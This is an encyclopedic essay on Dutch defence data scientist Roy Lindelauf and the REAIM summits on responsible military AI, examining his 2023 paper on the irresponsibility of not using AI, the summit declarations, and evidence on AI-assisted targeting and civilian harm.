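# Roy Lindelauf and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI

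## The 2023 summit in The Hague and Lindelauf's part in it

Roy Lindelauf is a Dutch professor of data science who works for the Netherlands Ministry of Defence. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The first took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, the second in Seoul in 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Lindelauf ran a workshop at the first summit. He later advised the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international body that the Dutch government announced at that summit.

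### Lindelauf's career

Lindelauf flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force before he turned to research. According to his GC REAIM biography, published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, he then took master's degrees in aerospace engineering and applied mathematics at Delft University of Technology. He received a doctorate from Tilburg University in 2011, in econometrics according to Leiden University's announcement of a lecture by him, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Military Purposes* (2023). His thesis dealt with covert networks, which are groups, such as terrorist cells, whose members have to coordinate without exposing one another. He studied them with network analysis and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He therefore came to military AI from modelling adversaries rather than from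 law or ethics.

Lindelauf holds the chair of Data Science in Military Operations at the Netherlands Defence Academy and heads the defence ministry's Data Science Centre of Excellence. He set up the centre with the ministry's Chief Information Office and the academy's Faculty of Military Sciences as a hub for the ministry's research on data science and AI, including work on detecting intrusions into computer networks and predicting where states will act next. He also has an endowed chair in data science, safety and security at Tilburg. Academic Jobs' *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf*, a listing that is not a strong source, dates that appointment to 1 June 2023 and names the defence ministry as its funder. If the listing is right, he was appointed at Tilburg a few months after the summit.

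The Dutch defence and foreign ministries organised the summit jointly, with South Korea as co-host. Lindelauf therefore took part as an employee of one of the organisers, which is relevant when he is described as an expert.

### Why the Netherlands called the summit

The summit began with a motion in the Dutch parliament. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) asked the government to press for a treaty or other binding international rules on new weapons that could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The motion does not mention AI. Ministers chose AI as the subject later because they regarded it as one of the most influential new technologies, with many military uses. By October 2021 they had also lowered the aim. In a letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), they described the planned conference as a concrete step towards international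 agreements on norms for military AI, based on existing international law.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister, warned that if countries did not make agreements now, "we will regret it later". In a letter of 26 January 2023, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), he and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, wrote that they wanted to make the need for military AI clearer as well as to start work on shared frameworks and safeguards. They cited the war in Ukraine as a reason to invest in the armed forces. The hosts never really treated whether armies should adopt AI as an open question. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, identified the same premise in the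 wider debate, that military AI is here to stay and the task is therefore to use it responsibly. People still disagreed, at the summit and elsewhere, about what "responsibly" requires.

About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, including 80 government delegations, as the two ministers reported to parliament on 23 June 2023 in a second letter with the same title, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023). The programme had three themes:

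- the technical character of AI, under the label "mythbusting": how reliable, predictable and explainable these systems are, and what a user has to understand in order to use one responsibly;
- deployment and use: what military AI does in practice, with its benefits and weak points;
- governance: which rules, standards and training exist, and what else might help.

More than 45 breakout sessions covered narrower subjects, including drone swarms, gender bias and AI in nuclear command and control. Companies demonstrated products in an exhibition hall, master's students played a simulation game, and Amnesty International collected signatures for a ban on killer robots.

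### From autonomous weapons to military AI in general

Until then, diplomats had mostly discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The main forum is a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the debate there is about meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of a system and influence over it to remain responsible for what it does. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a target, based on a recommendation he cannot check, is in the loop but arguably lacks meaningful control.

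*Vragen van het lid Hammelburg* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023) is a set of parliamentary questions with the ministers' answers. In it, the ministers acknowledged that governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins, or what meaningful human control involves. The ministers' own wording also changed between January, when they called meaningful human control essential to the debate on autonomous weapons, and April, when they said their core aim was to preserve human judgement.

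The organisers of REAIM did not try to settle this dispute. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022), which invited organisations to run sessions, left concerns about LAWS to "the appropriate fora" and set a broader scope for the summit, covering the use of force and all the steps and decisions that lead to it. That scope includes surveillance, data analysis and command systems as well as weapons.

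The broader scope has a good reason: it covers decision support, meaning AI that gathers, analyses or proposes while a person decides. For example, software might sift hours of drone footage and propose a list of targets, with an officer approving each one. This falls outside the definition of LAWS because a human makes the final choice, yet the software may have determined most of what the officer sees. The Asser Institute, a research institute for international law, observed that policy talks had concentrated heavily on autonomous weapons in its announcement of a summit session on decision support, *Panel Discussion on DSS and HMI at REAIM Summit* (2023). The drawback is that a wider subject makes it easier to agree on something general and leave the hardest case to a forum where talks were moving slowly.

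### The Call to Action

Governments at the summit agreed a four-page statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). The first sixteen of its 25 numbered points mostly record what the endorsers recognise or affirm, and the last nine contain the requests.

The endorsers recognise that armed forces that adopt AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, while those that adopt it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause unintended harm. They accept that AI could help reduce harm to civilians, but admit that they cannot foresee all its consequences. They say they will work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions", and they stress safeguards and human oversight, while noting that people have limited time and capacity. They also say that military personnel should "sufficiently understand" the systems they use, including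 possible bias in the data, and that armed forces should collect, share and delete data in line with international law.

The requests are milder than the title suggests. The endorsers invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, fund research and training, and exchange good practices. They invite universities and think tanks to propose practical methods, and call on companies to support responsible use and share their policies, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Finally, they invite everyone else to join.

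The text does not ban any system or use, define AI or responsible use, set a deadline, or provide a way to check whether anyone has acted on it. It does not mention "weapon" or "meaningful human control", and the phrases it uses in place of the latter are weaker. Holding a person accountable settles who answers for a decision afterwards, while meaningful human control concerns what that person could know and change beforehand. A commander could therefore be fully accountable for the output of a system he had no realistic chance of understanding. The point on sufficient understanding partly addresses this problem, but it gives no standard for "sufficient", so each army can set its own.

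The Call to Action is a political declaration, not a treaty. A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Governments usually sign it first and ratify it later, often after a vote in parliament. After that, a state that violates the treaty breaks the law, and other states can demand redress or, in some cases, go to an international court. A treaty can also set up inspections. A political declaration only records what governments support. A government can ignore or abandon it without legal consequences, though doing so is embarrassing and may cause some loss of trust. Declarations are quick to conclude, and rivals will endorse the same one. Existing law applies either way, so an army that uses AI has the same duty to spare civilians as an army that does not.

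This was a modest result compared with the 2019 motion, which asked for binding rules, though the ministers told parliament that they had carried out the motion with REAIM. Hammelburg, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked why they had not sought a commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. They answered that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to draw more political attention to the subject and contribute to stronger regulation in time. They added that few states wanted to negotiate a ban outside the existing United Nations talks, and that they doubted whether a treaty without the major military powers would work. An internal note, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), contains a blunter version of this reasoning, that binding agreements only make sense if enough countries support them. The government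 still favoured banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and regulating the rest, but it pursued both through the United Nations.

The official list of endorsers, from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), has 57 names. One of them is Palestine, which the Netherlands did not then recognise as a state, so "57 countries and territories" is the safest wording. Other published counts differ. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gave 60. The ministers wrote "almost 60" in April 2023 and "more than 50" in June, and the later defence minister Brekelmans (2026) said over 50 in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*.

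The United States, China, Britain and France are on the list of endorsing countries, and Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council missing from it. India, Israel and Ukraine are also absent, as is Austria, which has long campaigned for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Courthouse News reported on the closing day that twenty of the attending nations had not signed, for unclear reasons. Absence from the list is hard to interpret because a government may have found the text too strong or too weak, or may have needed more time.

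### Lindelauf's workshop

The evidence for Lindelauf's part in the 2023 summit is a single clause in his GC REAIM biography on the HCSS website, which describes him as "responsible for a workshop on Responsible AI in the Military" there. No known public source gives the workshop's title, speakers or content, and Lindelauf is not known to have commented on the Call to Action in Dutch or English. The organisers put only some of the breakout sessions on YouTube, so the workshop may not have been recorded. "Responsible for" suggests that he organised the workshop, but whether he also spoke at it is unknown.

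The workshop Lindelauf ran at the summit was separate from an expert workshop held more than three months earlier. On 31 October and 1 November 2022, fifty experts met at a naval site in Amsterdam to prepare the summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Expert workshop on responsible use of AI in military systems*. They concluded that soldiers who do not understand AI will either not use it or trust it too much, that military AI extends well beyond weapons to logistics and decision support, and that developers should address responsibility during design rather than leave it to later regulation. The government's account does not name Lindelauf, so it gives no basis for attributing these conclusions to him.

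Nothing connects Lindelauf with the drafting of the Call to Action either. According to the ministers' June letter, the text came out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and it also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society. Lindelauf may have been one of those academics, but the letter names none of them. Ollongren, the minister he worked under, gave the defence ministry's position at the close of the summit. The Government of the Netherlands quoted her as saying that AI allows faster and better-informed decisions, which protect Dutch troops and can limit casualties. Her statement is not evidence of Lindelauf's own view.

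Lindelauf's formal role in the REAIM process came later. His Tilburg University staff profile, *Roy Lindelauf*, dates his work as an expert member of GC REAIM from February 2024. The best evidence of his views at the time of the summit is a paper he co-wrote, which appeared the day before the summit opened.

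## The 2023 argument that not using military AI can be irresponsible

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues argued that armed forces can act wrongly by not using AI as well as by misusing it. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* accepted the six-page paper on 27 January 2023 and published it online on 14 February, so it was not a response to the Call to Action. Herwin Meerveld, the first author, worked with Lindelauf at the Data Science Centre of Excellence. Their co-authors, E. O. Postma and M. Postma, were at Tilburg University. The paper does not indicate which parts of the argument came from Lindelauf.

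### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the way a military staff plans an operation. Officers make many of the maps, estimates and assessments by hand, and they have to combine text, images, sound and numbers from a growing number of sources. This takes time, which gives the enemy a chance to act first. Planners also make mistakes, because people with too much information and too little time rely on mental shortcuts. One example in the paper is anchoring, where an initial list of good battle positions may bias how a group of aviators planning a helicopter mission judges every other position. Another is groupthink, where analysts converge on a shared view and stop questioning it.

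Meerveld and colleagues think AI can help with both the delay and the bias. Software can find patterns in more data than a staff can read. It could also counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, by checking the evidence against several competing explanations.

The ethical conclusion comes from a consequentialist approach, which judges conduct by its results, so harm that an army could have prevented counts against it much as harm it caused does. If AI can ease the limits of human thinking, ignoring it may increase the risks to soldiers and civilians, and this "would be irresponsible and unethical".

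The title is somewhat stronger than this conclusion, because it condemns not using AI, while the authors condemn ignoring what AI can do. An army that tested a targeting tool and rejected it as unreliable would not be ignoring what AI can do, so their reasoning does not make that refusal irresponsible.

### The four quadrants

The authors divide the debate on responsible military AI into four quadrants, by crossing humans and machines with strengths and weaknesses:

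| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | Highly complex tasks, which people still do better than machines | Cognitive bias, and a limited capacity to process data under time pressure |
| **Machines** | Large amounts of data, simulations at scale, logical reasoning, expandable memory | Built-in assumptions, and bias inherited from past human decisions |

They complain that most writers look only at machine weaknesses, and only at the final step, when a weapon engages a target. They want the debate to cover all four quadrants and every earlier step as well. As part of their evidence, they cite their own literature review (Meerveld and Lindelauf, in *Data Science in Military Decision-Making*), which found that most studies came from the social sciences and that few examined planning above the level of individual battles.

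The complaint that debate focused on weapons was fair in early 2023, and the Asser Institute had said much the same about policy talks. Critics of decision support also agree with it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They worry that the focus on weapons lets risky tools escape scrutiny, whereas Lindelauf and his co-authors worried that it would make armies overlook useful ones.

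### AI in the seven planning steps

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is a planning method that the US Army divides into seven steps. The authors hold that every step lends itself to automation. Suppose that a brigade has to capture a bridge:

1. **Receipt of mission.** The headquarters receives the order, alerts its staff and works out how much time it has.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff studies the task, the ground and the enemy. Software could analyse the terrain around the bridge, suggest routes and battle positions, and help to estimate the enemy's most likely plan.
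3. **Course of action development.** The staff drafts several ways to take the bridge. Lessons from earlier operations come in here, and a three-dimensional view of the ground could show whether the defenders would see an approaching column.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff plays out each plan against an imagined enemy in a wargame, where AI could help the players to understand how the adversary sees the situation.
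5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the plans against each other, for example on speed and expected losses.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander chooses a plan.
7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The staff writes the orders and hands them to the units that will carry them out.

The authors tie only wargaming and recorded lessons to particular steps, and the other placements here are based on what each step involves. They give no example for approval, which fits the consensus they report among policymakers that AI cannot fully replace human decisions. The paper's attention to particular tasks is a merit, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) names it as one of the few exceptions to a habit of discussing military AI as a single thing.

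Several of the paper's examples come from targeting, a process that feeds into the plan. Target system analysis breaks a system such as an enemy's air defences into parts and looks for those whose loss would weaken the enemy most. This normally takes months. The paper suggests that AI could help by recognising objects in satellite images and predicting where enemy troops will be. It also mentions existing tools for matching a weapon to a target and for collateral damage estimation, which forecasts the harm to civilians and their property. This last use is perhaps the paper's strongest example, since a more accurate forecast could lead a commander to choose a smaller bomb or call off the strike.

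These examples fit awkwardly with the authors' wish to move the debate away from weapons, because software that ranks targets helps determine who is attacked. A contributor to Articles of War's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024) noted that decision-support systems shape how information is processed, filtered and presented to their users.

### Rules from 770 variables

A 2022 article in a magazine of the Dutch Ministry of Defence sets out Lindelauf's own picture of what such support might look like. The scenario is fictitious. A NATO mission is operating in a country where several terrorist groups are active, and a system holds 770 variables on social, political and economic conditions, gathered over ten years. An algorithm analyses the data and produces rules about the chance that a particular group will attack an important port. The article gives two of them:

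- if the group has lost between zero and four leaders and receives money from other countries, the chance of an attack is very high;
- if the group has internal divisions, the chance of an attack within three months is low.

A human expert then turns the rules into policy. The rule about leaders and money leads to "predictive patrolling". The rule about divisions leads to a deepfake video in which the group's leaders appear to say things that set its members against each other. Meanwhile, other algorithms flag two suspicious ships heading for the port and score a network of 70,000 people and businesses there to produce a list of a hundred potential suspects. Special forces make some arrests, find explosives and prevent a large attack.

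Rules like these have an advantage over many AI models, because an officer can read them and ask whether they make sense. But they can still mislead. With 770 variables there are 296,065 possible pairs, so if only one pair in a thousand matched past attacks by chance, the algorithm would find almost 300 worthless rules. The rules also describe correlations, not causes. Perhaps groups that are already losing tend both to split and to attack less. In that case, a fake video that divides a strong group might achieve nothing, or might provoke an attack by a faction that wants to show its strength.

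If ten people at the port were involved and the software found all ten, the other ninety people on its list of suspects would still be innocent. Soldiers can release someone they arrested by mistake, but the same list would be far more dangerous if an air force used it to choose targets.

Lindelauf said that the models for this already existed in academia, but that intelligence services might need some time before they could work with them. He said people in the field were "grappling with the question" of whether to develop and use such capabilities without caveats, and pointed to work on building privacy and transparency into algorithms. He did not discuss the ethics of the deepfake, arguably the most troubling step in the scenario.

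Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that AI can speed up planning, but warns more generally that predictions from past data fail when an enemy does something unconventional. He also recalls that US commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and that units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors. A system trained on those records would have reproduced the exaggeration.

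### What the argument assumes

The 2023 paper contains no new experiment and no comparison of plans made with and without AI. Its conclusion depends on the factual premise that AI support improves decisions in practice. Most of its examples show that software can perform a task, not that a staff using the software makes better plans or causes fewer deaths. If a particular tool does not improve decisions, there is no duty to use it. The argument is therefore weaker as a general defence of military AI than the paper's title suggests, though it is strong where someone has tested a tool and found that it helps.

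In reply to the worry about giving AI too much autonomy, Lindelauf and his co-authors write that leaders need to know how developers designed a system, what its decisions depend on, which tasks suit automation and how to deal with technical errors. They would leave highly complex tasks to people and have software work alongside them. They also concede that no AI system can be entirely free of bias. Every learning system needs assumptions to make predictions about new cases, and one that learns from past human decisions will pick up the mistakes in them. They add that an army can learn something about its own past performance by finding this inherited bias.

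These replies are sensible but brief. They do not specify how much explanation is enough, or what a commander should do when there is no time to read it. Leaving complex tasks to people may also exclude more uses of AI than intended, because judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage is among the most complex military tasks.

They write that the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) "is generally considered to be illegal ...", even though such weapons might reduce the risks to soldiers. This overstates the agreement, because no treaty banned LAWS as a category when they wrote, and the Dutch government wanted to ban only those that cannot comply with international law. Nalin and Tripodi (2023) suggest that future machines might make ethical decisions resembling human ones, and that classifying systems precisely could help identify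 the most ethical weapon for a given mission.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with the paper's reasoning. If results determine what is responsible, an army ought to use an autonomous weapon that would save lives. But if some uses of AI are wrong whatever their results, a critic can argue that using software to select targets is one of them, and evidence of better performance would not refute that objection.

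### Whether officers trust AI too much

Many critics of decision-support software expect its users to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists this bias among the reasons such software can degrade the human judgement that compliance with the law depends on. Experiments with military participants have so far supported this expectation less than one might think.

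Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9% for the comparison group. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups failed to follow correct advice much more often, in about 44% and 45% of trials, but that measure also counts people who were simply confident in their first answer.

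*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when expected civilian harm was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

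This partly supports the 2023 paper, since explanations seem to change how officers treat AI advice. But being more willing to approve a strike does not mean judging better which strikes to approve. Officers who distrust good advice are also a problem for the argument, because a tool they ignore cannot save anyone. Survey experiments also cannot reproduce weeks of war in which software proposes hundreds of targets and superiors want results.

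### Speed, scale and civilian deaths

In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Bo and Dorsey (2024), who both work on international law, quote a sentence from the 2023 paper to illustrate why armies want AI. The sentence gives the aim as outpacing the opponent's "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It is about planning in general, but Bo and Dorsey think that rushing targeting decisions is dangerous for civilians. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which takes time. They add that critics consider the OODA loop a model for settings such as air combat that translates badly to a crowded city, where an officer who waits may see more and find better options.

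Bo and Dorsey's main example is Gaza. The magazine *+972* had reported that the Israeli military used to generate 50 targets a year, and that a system called the Gospel could generate more than 100 a day. An Israeli official told the magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target". Bo and Dorsey also cite a reported accuracy of 90%, which would make one target in ten wrong. Kahn and colleagues, however, think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on targets from Lavender, another Israeli system, were probably incorrect, and that its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That would move much of the blame from the software to the commanders.

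There is little evidence on actual outcomes. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when US forces there began to use Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects people and vehicles in images and video. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 such strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. These figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they also don't prove that AI caused the deaths. President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven's introduction, which relaxed the rules for strikes, and the Pentagon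 rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Detecting what people miss is the kind of machine strength that the 2023 paper describes, but Maven apparently could not establish who was in the vehicle.

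In a more recent case, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 157 people, including 120 children. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that AI systems played a role, though the US Defense Department had issued no official statement by July. The target database reportedly held outdated information about the school, and analysts had raised concerns years earlier. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI need not have created the error to make it worse, because it helped to carry old data quickly into an operation that reportedly hit about 5,000 targets in 96 hours. If the reports are right, the case weakens the 2023 argument's reply about inherited bias, because finding old mistakes in the data helps only if someone corrects them.

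Woodcock and Dorsey also reject the question of whether AI outperforms error-prone humans, because officers and software produce the outcome together. Similar doubts exist within GC REAIM. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), by Viveros Álvarez, one of its commissioners, opposes relying on AI to support target selection. Dorsey wrote a critical note, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), for the same series of expert papers to which Lindelauf contributed. Lindelauf's advisory role is therefore no evidence that the commission shared the view in the 2023 paper.

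Even accurate software that proposes only lawful targets could increase the harm to civilians. Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias, considers this the more serious risk, though he stresses that his argument is theoretical. The law permits attacks on enemy forces but does not oblige an army to strike every lawful target, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to do so. He imagines a human staff identifying a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system generating fifty a day, or about 18,000 a year. If AI made each strike ten times less harmful to civilians but the army attacked everything on the list, total harm would still be about 18 times as high.

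Meerveld and colleagues infer from better decisions that civilians will face lower risks, but this inference fails if the same software leads to many more attacks. Shereshevsky suggests stricter rules for strikes planned with AI, such as presuming them illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets. He admits that an enemy might exploit such rules by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies without the software would destroy much less in a bitter urban war.

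## From Seoul to A Coruña: voluntary norms and binding rules

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The outcome was the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), a non-binding text with twenty numbered points. It builds on the 2023 Call to Action and is more specific in several places.

### What the Blueprint added

The clearest change concerns weapons, a word that does not appear in the Call to Action. The Blueprint singles out uses that may deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also describes human control as especially important for every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This would cover software that warns a president of incoming missiles, because the warning informs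 the decision, as well as the launch order itself.

The endorsers went a little further on human control in general than in 2023. They acknowledged a need for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. They also wanted personnel to be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. But the text doesn't define "appropriate" or "adequately", which leaves the same gap as the Call to Action.

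The endorsers also encourage legal reviews, exchanges of good practice and confidence-building measures, such as sharing information so that rivals do not misread each other. They stress help for developing countries and say that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. The word "commit" occurs three times, for further discussions, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue, and no government committed itself to testing a system before using it or to withdrawing one that failed.

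GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) reports that 63 states endorsed the Blueprint. Another count gives 61, perhaps because some governments joined late. The United States endorsed it, but China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not.

No known public record shows that Lindelauf attended the Seoul summit. GC REAIM reported that its commissioners and experts took an active part, but did not name them. His documented link to this phase is his expert membership of the commission, which Tilburg University lists as running from 1 February 2024 to 1 June 2026.

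### How GC REAIM worked

The Dutch foreign ministry set up the commission, and HCSS ran its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea, chaired it. Yun and seventeen commissioners decided its recommendations, and 31 experts, including Lindelauf, advised them. The commission met in five regions of the world from July 2024, invited outsiders to criticise its work in early 2025 and collected a last round of comments that summer. Lindelauf's employer, the Dutch defence ministry, was one of the bodies that commented, separately from his work as an adviser.

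According to GC REAIM, responsibility for the report's conclusions "rests solely with the Chair and Commissioners", and the text does not necessarily reflect the experts' views. Five commissioners formed the drafting committee. The commission also thanked three experts, not including Lindelauf, for sustained work on the text. A footnote cites a policy note he wrote with Meerveld to support a passage on the different settings in which armed forces operate, but nothing shows that any of the recommendations came from him.

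The report, published in September 2025, has five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, and work out in detail which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that people keep control of the decision to authorise nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility from a system's design to its retirement, with proper training and rigorous testing.
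4. Set up a permanent international dialogue that includes companies and civil society. A yearly REAIM meeting could be its starting point.
5. Create a central network of experts to help states that lack knowledge or capacity.

The commission asks for something binding only in its nuclear recommendation, and even there it is ambiguous. It says states could pursue the commitment through national policy declarations, which are not normally binding, or through an international agreement. It does not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons in any of its five recommendations.

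### The case for voluntary norms

In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) explain why governments might start with norms. Sweijs was GC REAIM's scientific adviser and Romansky was its project coordinator. They use "norms" to mean shared expectations about appropriate behaviour, which become law only when states codify them. Norms are flexible, so states can agree on conduct that the law does not yet cover and revise the agreement as the technology changes.

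They use the political scientist Martha Finnemore's account of how norms spread. A few "norm entrepreneurs" propose a norm and the language for it. If enough important states accept it, joining becomes attractive to others and the norm spreads quickly. Eventually states follow it as a matter of course. On this account, it matters a great deal who endorses a text like the Blueprint, because a norm that powerful states abandon may never reach the point where others feel they should join.

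Some evidence suggests that the summits have influenced governments. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research ran in 2025. Officials said that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed national strategies, and that REAIM had contributed to their legal reviews of new weapons. Many African strategies emerged in 2024 and 2025, which participants took as a sign that the previous year's consultations had worked. This evidence is weak because the officials were describing their own progress at meetings that the summit's organisers had convened, and nobody compared their countries with similar ones that had stayed away. South Korea and Spain, both summit hosts, paid for the study.

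Voluntary texts also cover more than the treaty talks. A treaty on LAWS would probably leave out decision support, which the Blueprint mentions. For anyone worried about the tools in Lindelauf's 2023 paper, this is a substantial argument for the REAIM approach.

Sweijs and Romansky acknowledge that a government can endorse a norm for its reputation and change nothing, which they call "norm signalling". It can also interpret the norm so broadly that its existing conduct already complies. They think a norm has a real effect only if states can adopt it, verify that others comply and enforce it. The Blueprint was easy to adopt, but it contains no means of verification or enforcement, and military secrecy would make verification hard in any case.

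### The case for binding rules

Some critics spoke at the first summit. A March 2023 post in Opinio Juris, based on one of the summit's breakout sessions, explains how talk of "responsible AI" might get in the way of law. The term has no agreed meaning, so each state can define it for itself and will then tend to prefer its own declaration or code of conduct to common rules. Publishing one can let a state appear to act while it avoids legal obligations. The post also describes officials at the summit who presented their own side's military AI as responsible and other states' as automatically irresponsible. This framing makes a common rule look like a concession to an adversary.

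Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who later became a GC REAIM commissioner, asked on another panel whether armed forces would actually use AI responsibly. If not, he said, governments had to think about how to respond, especially by setting binding international norms. His point holds however one defines "responsible", because even a clear voluntary standard would fail if armies under pressure ignored it.

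An argument for new law also came from industry. Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, told the summit that governments should give more guidance on accountability because the existing law of war "is not precise enough". His claim counts against the view that existing law and good practice are sufficient.

The claim that voluntary norms are insufficient is easier to defend than the claim that they obstruct binding ones. To show obstruction, a critic would need evidence that some states would have accepted a treaty had there been no declaration to sign instead. The United States is the best candidate, since it endorsed the first two REAIM texts and resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. But Russia has resisted such rules at least as firmly without endorsing the Call to Action, so it did not need REAIM as an excuse. The Dutch government has pursued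 both REAIM and new rules on autonomous weapons at the same time.

The 2025 consultations supported the complaint about vagueness. Afina found a "fundamental misalignment" over the word "responsible". Some states wanted the talks to prevent AI from making armed forces more lethal. Others thought that being responsible required them to develop and use military AI, within the law, because of how wars are now fought. The second view resembles the argument of Lindelauf's 2023 paper, although there is no evidence that those governments took it from him. States with such different aims can endorse the same sentence about responsible use without agreeing on much.

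### What Lindelauf is on record as saying

Lindelauf has made no known public statement for or against a treaty. The closest is in the 2023 paper, where he and his co-authors wrote that LAWS are generally considered illegal and immoral. They were describing what they took to be the general opinion, not calling for new law.

Lindelauf discussed accountability on Dutch radio on 2 December 2024, in an extra episode of *De Strateeg*, a podcast the station BNR makes with HCSS. The other guest was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft who sat on GC REAIM's drafting committee. According to HCSS's *Strategische Vragen*, they had to answer the question of who is responsible if an AI-controlled drone hits the wrong target.

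The question is difficult because several people contribute to such a mistake. An operator launches the drone, a commander approves the mission, a company trains the software and an official decides to buy it. The Blueprint's endorsers had agreed three months earlier that responsibility can never pass to a machine, but that does not help to decide which of the people involved is responsible.

No transcript or written summary of the conversation is known, so Lindelauf's answer is not on the written record. The programme's announcement introduces the episode by saying that armed forces should not fall behind in AI and should invest heavily in it, and that machines are increasingly making decisions about life and death. It quotes neither guest, so these statements are not evidence of his view. It also says listeners will hear the two men "again", which suggests there was an earlier episode.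 That may be the one HCSS lists as related, whose title translates as "Dutch security depends on AI in the military domain".

### A Coruña and the loss of support

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than planned. The outcome document, Pathways to Action, attracted fewer endorsements than either of the earlier texts:

| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
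|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 57 countries and territories | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 or 63 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 states by 26 February 2026 | No | No |

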